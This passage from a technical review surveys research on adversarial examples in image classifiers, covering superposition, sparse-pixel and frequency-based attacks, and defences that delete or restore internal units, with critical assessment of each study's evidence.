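where T_min(X) is the most compact summary that keeps all the information about the label. Their main theorem states that R must be above zero whenever adversarial examples exist.

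The proof holds only if adversarial examples occur in the data, because inputs that never occur don't affect entropy. For example, a classifier might have one input that is always 0 for one class and always 10 for the other. This input contains no surplus information, but if the classifier's threshold is 0.5, adding 0.6 to any 0 changes its classification. Removing redundant features therefore can't guarantee robustness, because a badly placed boundary is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

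The measurements are also mixed. Wang and colleagues compressed clean and attacked images to see which contained more information. On CIFAR-10, the average compressed size rose from 741.36 bytes to 872.40 for the one-step gradient attack, but only to 741.56 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attack can therefore succeed while adding almost no complexity by this measure.

Wang and colleagues also found that as adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) made a network more robust, the entropy of its last-layer features fell. Two later studies seem to contradict this finding. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022), the more robust networks had more channels that nearly duplicated one another. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) compared two versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the adversarially trained one could lose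 far more of its last-layer neurons at random before its accuracy on new tasks fell much.

The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of redundancy. Wang and colleagues use the term for information that is irrelevant to the label, while in the later studies it means several neurons carrying the same information. Duplicate neurons add no information, but deleting a few of them may not stop an attack because the remaining copies can still carry its effect.

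### Features that share space

A network can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Here a feature is a direction in the network's activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, so any third direction must overlap with at least one of them. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it:

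reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum runs over all the other features, where aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between the directions of features i and j. This sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each one's activity by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

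This is the linear account with overlaps between features in place of weights. It predicts that an attack will slightly activate many unrelated features to change the few that decide the label. The attack's effect might then look spread out in one layer and concentrated in a later one.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea in very small networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper didn't claim that superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since other theories could explain them too.

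Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated and extended these experiments. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct the input. They varied how often each feature was active, from 100% to 10% of the time. When features are active less often, a network represents more of them in the same number of hidden units. The attack was a single gradient step with a length equal to 10% of the average input length.

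Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the original paper's attack. Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along one axis, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis also tried adversarial training on equal parts clean and attacked data, which reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

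Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task instead. Each input contains separate evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through m dimensions. They derived the best attack from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

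Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read the two classes. PGD perturbations closely matched this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

The match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The same formula gives the best L2 attack on any linear network of this form, whether or not its features overlap, and PGD is designed to find such attacks.

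Experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. With two dimensions, increasing the number of classes from two to eight lowered robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. With five dimensions, increasing the number of classes from five to 20 lowered it from 92.0% to 33.5%.

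They also tested whether attacks made for one network worked on another. When the input features were unrelated, networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

These results show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable, but, as Stevinson and colleagues note, they don't show that it is necessary. The task also leaves out the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because its labels depend only on total evidence. Those features therefore can't explain why these networks are vulnerable, though they might contribute to the vulnerability of a network trained on photographs.

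### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features a network drops when adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and multiplied 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

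The result is clear partly because the experiment makes the two groups so different. When a feature is active 10% of the time, the average input has a length of roughly nine, so the attack has a length of nearly one, more than four times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. Training also gives the network little incentive to keep the non-robust features. It minimises squared error, and missing the largest non-robust value completely gives a squared error of only 0.04, compared with 36 for the largest robust value.

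In a classifier, by contrast, many weak features can together account for most of the accuracy, as in the data Tsipras and colleagues studied. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than ordinary training. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove weak features selectively, but not how much accuracy a real classifier would lose as a result.

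*Feature Purification* (2020) proposes instead that adversarial training keeps a network's features but cleans them up. After ordinary training, each neuron responds mainly to a few features but also slightly to many others. An attacker can exploit all these slight responses together, so the perturbation is spread over many features. Adversarial training removes the slight responses, so attacks on the resulting network should use fewer features. Consistent with this account, perturbations for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 looked like noise before adversarial training and more like parts of real images after it.

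If this is right, attacks are most spread out in ordinary networks, where a defender most needs them to be concentrated.

### Superposition in larger networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They put a narrow layer just before the output and varied its width.

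An attack that makes a model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

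But widening the layer hardly made the network more robust. On CIFAR-10, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the small gain under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. The small gain also means that most of the vulnerability in these networks doesn't come from overlap in the last layer. It could come from superposition in earlier layers, which they didn't measure in this experiment, or from something else.

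Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on activations from earlier layers of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. In the last of the four stages they examined, a clean image activated 126 SAE features on average, an image attacked with PGD activated 351, and an image attacked with a one-step method activated 128.

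The PGD result fits the prediction that attacks activate many features slightly. But Gorton and Lewis only counted active features and didn't restore or delete any, so their counts don't show how many features the attack needs. The one-step attack shows that an attack doesn't have to activate many more features at that stage.

SAE features can help a defender only if they capture the attack. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and might leave out a small perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They collected 10,000 images that the model classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. Then they replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it.

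| Layer with the SAE | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

The attack almost always still worked after the activations passed through the SAE. Even at layer 11, the SAE corrected 11% of the attacked images but caused errors on 14% of the clean ones, so this step is not a defence by itself. The test does show that SAE features carry enough of the attack to cause the error, so a defender could look for the attack there. It doesn't show how many of the 49,152 features matter, because Stevinson and colleagues didn't delete them selectively. It also doesn't measure how far an attack spreads across a vision transformer's layers.

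All of these experiments used image models or toy networks, which are tiny compared with today's large language models. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that the mechanism persists in larger models, which have more dimensions but also more concepts to store. Gorton and Lewis could make a real network more robust and watch superposition fall, but they had no way to reduce superposition directly and test whether the network became more robust. Without that experiment, nobody can say how much of a large model's vulnerability comes from superposition.

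## Do attacks on images work through a few pixels or regions?

Pixels are the easiest features to test because an experimenter can count, restore or cover them without knowing anything about the network. An attacker often needs to change only a few pixels to fool it. Dense attacks, which change most or all of the pixels, have more effect in some parts of an image than in others, but those parts usually contain thousands of pixels.

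### How few pixels an attacker has to change

The earliest L0 attacks are now mainly of historical interest. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of 2016, uses gradients to rank pixels by how much changing them should help. The one-pixel attack of 2017 uses an evolutionary search and, despite its name, can change several pixels. In 2019, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard presented a much faster attack, *SparseFool*, which treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image. They compared all three on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on CIFAR-10:

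| Attack | Pixels changed, digits (of 784) | Success | Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 (of 1,024) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 38 | 95.7% | 40 | 100% |
| One-pixel attack | 74 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| SparseFool | 13 | 99.9% | 13 | 100% |

The pixel counts are medians. Modas and colleagues tried the one-pixel attack on only 100 images because it was so slow. These attacks often miss the smallest set of pixels that would work. For example, the one-pixel attack needed far fewer pixels than SparseFool on CIFAR-10 but far more on the digits.

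On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SparseFool fooled four ordinary classifiers every time. For ResNet-101 it changed 0.23% of the pixels, or about 115 in a 224 × 224 picture. When Modas and colleagues instead set a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum, they fooled the classifiers only 9.6–18.2% of the time, so the choice of pixels matters.

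An attacker who changes fewer pixels usually has to change each one more. In one image, the SparseFool attack altered 0.227% of the pixels when the changed pixels could take any colour, but 4.296% when each value had to stay within 10 of the original on a 0 to 255 scale.

Newer attacks often set the number of pixels to change in advance and try to get as many images as possible misclassified. One of the strongest is Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). It uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels but keeps a change only if a test shows it helps. The table gives the accuracy left after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

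| Images | How the model was trained | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 10 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against dense attacks (nine models) | 20 | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against sparse attacks (two models) | 20 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 20 | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 50 | 3.3% |
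| ImageNet | Against dense attacks (four models) | 50 | 4.0–26.4% |

σ-zero, an attack from 2025, left the ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 26.7% accuracy at five pixels. It is at some disadvantage here because it searches for the smallest perturbation, not the best use of a fixed number of pixels. The usual benchmark, sparse-AutoAttack, runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. It left 5.7% accuracy, about the same as GRS.

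Training against dense attacks gives limited protection against sparse ones, but training against sparse attacks helps considerably. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested several networks trained against sparse attacks on CIFAR-100. The most robust one classified 63.8% of clean images correctly, and 55.3% when sparse-AutoAttack could change ten pixels. Vulnerability to changes in a few pixels therefore depends partly on how a classifier is trained.

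When an attack fails, a small set of pixels that would fool the model may still exist. On the more robust of the two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks, the best purely gradient-based attack in sparse-AutoAttack left 80.5% accuracy, while GRS left 58.0%. Testing only with the first attack would have overestimated the model's robustness by more than 22 points.

### Where the gradient is a good guide

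In its GRS experiments, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also tested how well gradients rank pixels. Partway through a search on ImageNet, it compared the gradient's estimates of the effects of changing single pixels with the measured effects. For pixels the attack had already altered, the usual estimate for restoration, the change multiplied by the gradient, had a rank correlation with the real effect of 0.43 on the ordinary model and 0.63–0.65 on the robust ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For pixels the attack had not yet altered, the correlation was only 0.06–0.12.

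On these models, the gradient is a fair guide to which altered pixels an attack needs, but a poor guide to which other pixels could replace them. A researcher could use it to find one critical subset without knowing much about how many alternatives exist. But on the two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks, the gradient tended to rank both kinds of pixels in the wrong order.

### Pruning a dense perturbation

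To find out whether a dense attack relies on a few of its pixels, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, took attacked ImageNet pictures and divided them into regions of 13 × 13 pixels. They restored one region at a time and measured how much the right class's score rose and how much the wrong class's score fell. The balance between the two is

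r = log₂(fall in the wrong class's score / rise in the right class's score)

If restoring a region lowers the wrong class's score by 4 and raises the right class's score by 1, then r = 2, and the perturbation there mainly promotes the wrong class. If restoring it lowers the wrong class's score by 1 and raises the right class's by 4, then r = −2, and the perturbation mainly suppresses the right class. Xu and colleagues treated regions with r between −1 and 1 as doing both. They saw a similar pattern inside the network, where masking some of the affected channels made the network more robust.

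Next, they ranked the regions by the sum of the two effects and discarded the weakest ones, which together made up no more than 30% of the total effect. They then reran each attack, allowing changes only in the remaining regions. Each pixel has three colour values. The table shows the average number of these values that each attack changed over 5,000 images on a ResNet classifier.

| Attack | Values changed before | Values changed after | Share kept | Success after |
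|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps along the gradient's sign | 266,031 | 61,055 | 23% | 96.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 8% | 100% |
| EAD, which favours sparse changes | 66,584 | 20,147 | 30% | 100% |
| Str-attack, which favours changes in compact groups | 30,823 | 18,744 | 61% | 100% |

For Carlini and Wagner's attack, regions covering only about 8% of the image had roughly 70% of the measured effect, which is good evidence that the effect was uneven. The 100% success rate of attacks confined to those regions is weaker evidence, because the optimiser made a new perturbation for them. It shows that such attacks can work, but not that the original perturbation would have worked with the rest of the image restored.

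The new attack was only slightly larger than the old one, with an L2 distance of 0.727 instead of 0.697. But the attack that follows the gradient's sign needed about twice the L-infinity distance after pruning, 0.035 instead of 0.017. And 8% of the image is still about 7,000 pixels, far more than the 50 or so that often suffice when each pixel can change freely.

An attack may also need regions away from the object. Xu and colleagues tried confining attacks to the area that supported the right class. In one picture, where the attack got a flatworm classified as a knot, this restriction raised the largest change in any region from 0.25 to 1.2. The original attack had worked largely by promoting "knot" in other parts of the picture, so a defender who protected only the flatworm would have missed much of it.

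### The recognisable part of a perturbation

Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over many networks. The averaged perturbations did more damage inside the object's outline than outside it, and they often look like a faint negative of the object. Participants who saw only the perturbation picked the original object from 20 classes 80.7% of the time. Subtracting an object's features from the picture lowers their contrast, which makes the object harder for a network to recognise. When Menn and colleagues targeted a particular wrong class, the averaged perturbation added features of that class, such as a larger and redder comb to turn a hen into a cock.

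Menn and colleagues also made the perturbations up to five times as strong. In a version without added random noise, the part inside the outline eventually lowered accuracy to 11.3%, while the background part never lowered it below 61.4%. The small size of the background changes therefore doesn't fully explain their weak effect. However, they only scaled up the existing background perturbation, and an attacker limited to the background would search for a better one.

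It is less clear whether an ordinary attack on one network follows the same pattern. Averaging perturbations across networks removes what is specific to one network and keeps what many share. For one attack method, VGG-16, an image classifier, identified the original object from 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those made on a single network, which is about chance. The recognisable part may therefore be a better explanation of why some attacks work on many networks than of how an attack fools a single one.

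### Undoing an attack by blurring part of the image

Unlike restoration, blurring part of an image doesn't require the clean version. Fong and Vedaldi applied their deletion game to 5,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, blurring a small region of each to make the network stop predicting the wrong label. The network then predicted the label it had given the clean picture in 40.64% of cases, and the true label in 37.32%. These figures differ because the network had also misclassified some of the clean pictures. The label it had given the clean picture was among its top five predictions in every case.

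The optimiser chose the region using only the attacked picture, so this is closer to a real defence than a restoration test is. In most pictures, however, the original answer did not become the top prediction again, perhaps because the attack had also hidden real evidence for it.

The test also did not compare these masks with random masks of the same size. Blurring smooths away fine perturbations wherever it is applied, so some of the recoveries may have had little to do with the choice of region. On a clean picture, the procedure would blur the object itself, because it targets whatever supports the network's current answer. A defender would therefore have to identify attacked pictures first. Fong and Vedaldi found that the masks could help with this, because those for attacked pictures looked abnormal. A classifier trained on the masks distinguished attacked from clean pictures with 93.6%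 accuracy.

### Patches and glasses

Some attacks are deliberately confined to one part of the image. An attacker can put a printed patch in a scene, or wear patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system. The rest of the image stays the same, so covering the patch or glasses removes the entire perturbation, but finding them is difficult.

In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) ranked pixels by how much they supported the network's answer and removed them 100 at a time. The predicted label fell faster in the network's ranking of classes on 200 pictures with an adversarial patch than on clean pictures. The researchers suggest this is because the evidence in a clean picture usually comes from several places, such as a cat's ear and tail, while a patch's evidence is concentrated in one place.

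Covering the most important region can also change the label of a clean picture if that region contains most of the object, so this test alone didn't separate clean pictures from attacked ones well enough. TaintRadar therefore narrows the region down. After covering it, the detector picks the classes whose scores rise most, finds the areas that had been lowering each class's score, and keeps only the overlap. These areas tend to coincide at the patch in an attacked picture, while in a clean one they are scattered and overlap little. TaintRadar then covers the overlap and raises an alarm if the predicted label drops too far.

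In tests with patches of one size in the corner of a picture, TaintRadar caught 91.5–99.7% of successful attacks, depending on the patch, and raised false alarms on 6.25% of clean pictures. In a video of a banana with a printed patch beside it, the classifier labeled 598 of 600 frames a toaster, and TaintRadar flagged 88.63% of those 598.

TaintRadar caught only 73.4% of the attacks with glasses. The network also relies heavily on the area around the eyes to recognise clean faces, so the effect of removing that area is a less reliable sign of tampering. When Li and colleagues designed a patch attack with full knowledge of TaintRadar, it succeeded on 25% of 200 pictures while changing 7% of each.

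TaintRadar detects attacks but doesn't recover the right label, although some other defences guarantee the right label against certain patches by covering parts of the picture. Its results also provide little evidence about dense attacks, which have no single small area that a defender can cover.

### Few pixels or few frequencies

A perturbation that changes every pixel may still be simple when described as a sum of wave patterns. Any image can be described this way, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies carrying fine detail. In a row of four pixels, changes of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 affect every pixel but form a single wave. Changing only the first pixel by 0.1, however, produces a pattern that contains every frequency.

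Researchers once widely believed that adversarial perturbations were high-frequency noise. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) summarises the case for this view. Several studies had found that perturbations were mostly high-frequency, and networks often rely on fine texture that people barely notice. Blurring and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, also had some early success as defences. If the view were right, a defender could remove the perturbation by filtering out high frequencies and still keep most of the picture.

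*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations for an ordinary network were spread about evenly across all frequencies. They contained more high-frequency content than natural images, which are mostly low-frequency. A filter that removes the high frequencies leaves the rest of the perturbation in place, so it doesn't make the network robust.

The frequencies that matter most also vary between datasets. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output. For normally trained networks, these were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, the source of much of the earlier evidence, but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. Attacks restricted to particular frequencies confirmed the difference. After adversarial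 training on CIFAR-10, low-frequency attacks became more effective than high-frequency ones.

Maiya and colleagues also object to using filters to identify which frequencies an attack needs. Low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so removing them damages recognition whether or not the attack uses them. When they trained networks on images missing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, accuracy dropped by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A defender therefore can't remove some of the frequencies that matter to ImageNet attacks without making the network much less accurate.

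Adversarial perturbations also seem to be redundant across frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) split perturbations into low- and high-frequency parts and found that either part could still greatly reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets to divide images into coarse and fine parts, and then divided those parts again. Across three datasets, four networks and two attacks, clean and attacked images differed most in the finer details of the coarse part. But none of the wavelets tested could fully separate the perturbation from the image, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences made the attacks work.

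### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes its patterns from the data instead of using fixed waves. The first component is the pattern along which the training images vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. According to *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025), work from 2017 showed that discarding the components with the least variation forced attackers to make larger perturbations.

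In ordinary PCA, each component can depend on every pixel. Steunou and colleagues tried sparse PCA, in which each component depends on only a few pixels, about 5% in their experiments with handwritten digits. They reduced each image to between 100 and 200 components, either ordinary or sparse, and trained the same small network on the result. The main attacks used gradients through the whole system, including the PCA step.

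Under a one-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, accuracy on the digits fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was close to chance with ordinary PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also did better at telling aeroplanes from frogs in small greyscale images. These tasks are easy, and ordinary PCA is a modest baseline. Steunou and colleagues also chose the components using clean images, so the results don't show that the attacks depended on a few critical pixels.

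It fits the linear account of adversarial examples. For a linear classifier on top of the components, Steunou and colleagues prove that no L-infinity attack smaller than

ε = m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

can change the answer. Here m is how far the clean score is from the boundary, and ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the pixels' weights. In their definition, the squares of a component's weights add up to 1. If a classifier uses one component that weights all 784 pixels equally, each weight is 1/28 and the sum is 28. If the component reads only 39 pixels, each weight is about 0.16 and the sum is about 6.2, so an attacker has to change each pixel about 4.5 times as much.

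Under an L2 limit, the divisor is instead the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is 1 in both cases, so sparsity gives no advantage in this example. In the experiments, sparse PCA did help against L2 attacks, but its advantage was largest against L-infinity attacks.

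## Do attacks on image classifiers run through a few internal units?

Units deep inside a classifier combine evidence from much of the image, so an attack that changes every pixel slightly could do its damage through a few of them. Researchers have tested this by deleting, weakening, restoring or repairing selected units. In some networks, a handful of units accounts for a substantial part of an attack's effect. But deleting them leaves much of the damage in place, and the units an attack disturbs most are often necessary for the network to work properly.

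### Deleting the units that change most

In *DeepCloak*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017) tried the simplest version of this defence, based on the theory that attackers exploit features a classifier doesn't need. For each training image, they made an adversarial version with a single gradient step and recorded how much each feature changed in the last layer before classification. They added up the changes over all the images and permanently set the features with the largest totals to zero, without retraining the network.

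| Network and dataset | Features in the layer | Share deleted | Accuracy on attacked images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 1% | 29.6% → 39.2% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 2% | 29.6% → 42.3% | 94.3% → 91.3% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 6% | 29.6% → 41.7% | 94.3% → 90.2% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10% | 23.6% → 26.3% | 93.6% → 93.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 640 | 10% | 25.5% → 29.7% | 95.4% → 94.6% |
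| Small network, handwritten digits | 200 | 10% | 55.9% → 58.4% | 98.3% → 98.1% |

Deleting 1% of the ResNet's features, only two or three of them, recovered almost ten percentage points of accuracy, a striking gain for so few features. But the gains stopped at 2%, with about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack recovered. In the other three networks, deleting between 20 and 64 features recovered only two to four points. The attack was partly concentrated in a few features in the ResNet, but there is little sign of this in the other networks.

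Xu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared their chosen units with random ones. They studied the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152. For each channel, they marked the parts of an image where it was most active and measured how much this area changed under PGD. They then masked ten of the most sensitive channels that also responded to a recognisable concept, such as a type of object.

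| Images | No channels masked | Ten random channels masked | Ten chosen channels masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 41.7% | 40.5% | 60.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 31.0% | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 18.8% | 18.3% | 39.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 15.7% | 14.3% | 33.6% |

Masking random channels slightly lowered accuracy under attack, so the improvement came from the choice of channels. Masking the selected half a percent of the layer recovered half the accuracy lost to a 10-step attack. The gain stayed at around 20 points as the attack grew longer, but accuracy without the mask kept falling, so the mask recovered only 29% of the loss from a 100-step attack. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also don't specify whether PGD attacked the masked network or the original one, which greatly affects what the results show about masking as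 a defense.

Their examples suggest one reason why deletion recovers only part of the loss. When an attack made the classifier label a table lamp as a studio couch, channels that detect sofas became more active and channels that detect lamps became less active. As in the panda example, deletion can remove the false evidence but can't restore the true evidence.

### Disturbed units are often useful ones

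*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) ranks units in almost the same way as DeepCloak. It uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel, and defines a neuron's sensitivity as its change under attack, averaged over the values in the channel and over many images.

They tested whether sensitive channels also cause the error by looking at the layer just before the output in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. In that layer, a channel's direct contribution to the wrong class is its value multiplied by a weight. The rank correlation between sensitivity and this contribution was 0.36 to 0.53, depending on which wrong class the attack targeted. Sensitivity therefore helps identify which channels matter, but a defender who relied on it alone would delete many harmless channels and miss many harmful ones.

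Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of channels by a number β. In a comparison network, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other channels. With β at 0.95, the two networks had similar clean accuracy, and the one with weakened sensitive channels did better under attack. As β fell further, the clean accuracy of the network with weakened sensitive channels dropped quickly, collapsing at about 0.7, while the comparison network still worked. The network with weakened sensitive channels then also did worse under attack, because it could no longer recognise even clean images.

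This fits the theory that attackers exploit features that carry real evidence about the label. It seems to conflict with DeepCloak, which deleted 10% of a VGG network's features while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points. A likely reason for the difference is that DeepCloak changes a single layer near the output, while Zhang and colleagues identified sensitive channels throughout the network, where weakening one layer also affects every layer after it.

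Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, tested what happens if the defender knows which units changed most on each image. They used ResNet-18 networks with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. An "oracle" with access to the clean image picked the 50 activations that had changed most in the layer before the output, and the network set them to zero. They tried this mask during training, testing, and both.

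| Mask in training | Mask in testing | Accuracy under PGD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| No | Yes | 39.3% | 84.5% |
| Yes | No | 44.7% | 80.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.6% | 83.2% |

In an already trained network, masking the activations that the attack had changed most made the attack more successful. Those activations must still have contained evidence for the right answer, which the network had learned to use. When the network was trained with the mask as well, it learned to classify without those activations, and the attack barely reduced its accuracy.

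The 81.6% result is not a usable defence, because a deployed model has no oracle. It may also overstate what removing features can achieve. The oracle uses the clean image to choose the mask, so the pattern of zeros could itself reveal information about the right label, and a network trained with such masks could learn to use that information. Ozfatura and colleagues don't test for this.

One version of the defence works from the received image alone. It searches near that image for one that minimises the activations in the layer before the output, on the theory that attacks add false activations. It then masks the 50 activations that differ most between the two images. Accuracy under PGD was 63.4%, compared with 47.3% for adversarial training alone, and clean accuracy was 82.2%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose less, from 23.9% to 28.6%. The experiments don't include an attack designed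 to mislead the search, a test that is especially important for defences that adjust themselves at test time.

### Restoring half of the first layer

Most of the experiments so far chose units late in the network. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, began with the first layer, and they could rank its units without running any attack. Each unit is a filter, the small grid of weights that produces one channel. If no pixel changes by more than ‖r‖∞, the filter's output can't change by more than

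‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights. For example, suppose an attacker may change each pixel by 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. A filter whose weights add up to 5 can have its output moved by up to 50, but one whose weights add up to 0.5 can be moved by at most 5. Borkar and colleagues ranked the filters by this sum and found that the ranking matched the disturbance they measured fairly well.

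Their attacks use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network when added to almost any image. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, and removed the perturbation's effect from only the top half of the first layer's filters.

| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked, with half the filters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
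| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Restoring half the channels in a single later layer also worked well in most cases. In VGG-16, it always brought back at least 84% of the clean accuracy.

However, half of a layer is not a small subset, so the result doesn't show that the attack was concentrated. In the earlier example, the attack was spread evenly across 1,000 equally weighted features, and restoring just over half of them still stopped it. Borkar and colleagues don't report results for restoring a random half or the bottom half, so we can't tell how much the ranking mattered. The experiment also tests restoration rather than deletion, and deleting half of the first layer would presumably do the network a great deal of harm.

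### How an attack spreads through the layers

An attack's effect usually grows as it passes through a network. To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues divided the change in each channel's output by the size of its clean output. Under a weak PGD attack on the ordinary VGG-16, this relative change averaged 0.72 in the tenth convolutional layer and 1.48 in the thirteenth and last. In an adversarially trained version, the averages were 0.12 and 0.23.

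They also compared attacks aimed at ten different wrong classes. In the early layers, these attacks disturbed largely the same channels, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. In the late layers, the attacks disturbed a different set of channels for each target class. A defender who deletes channels might therefore need only one list for the early layers, but may need a separate list for each target class in the late layers.

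*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this growth from layer to layer. It studies ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers. Its main attack, IGO, alters an image until the network's internal summary of it closely matches that of a different image. The altered image's summary stayed very similar to the original's in the first three layers, then diverged gradually in the middle layers and sharply in the last three.

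To find the neurons responsible, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient and added up the results over the patches of the image. They did this for a clean image and its attacked version, took the top few percent of neurons from each, and kept those that were in the attacked list but not in the clean one:

A = top(x′) ∖ top(x)

This rule spares neurons that matter on both images, which avoids some of the harm Zhang and colleagues saw when they weakened useful channels.

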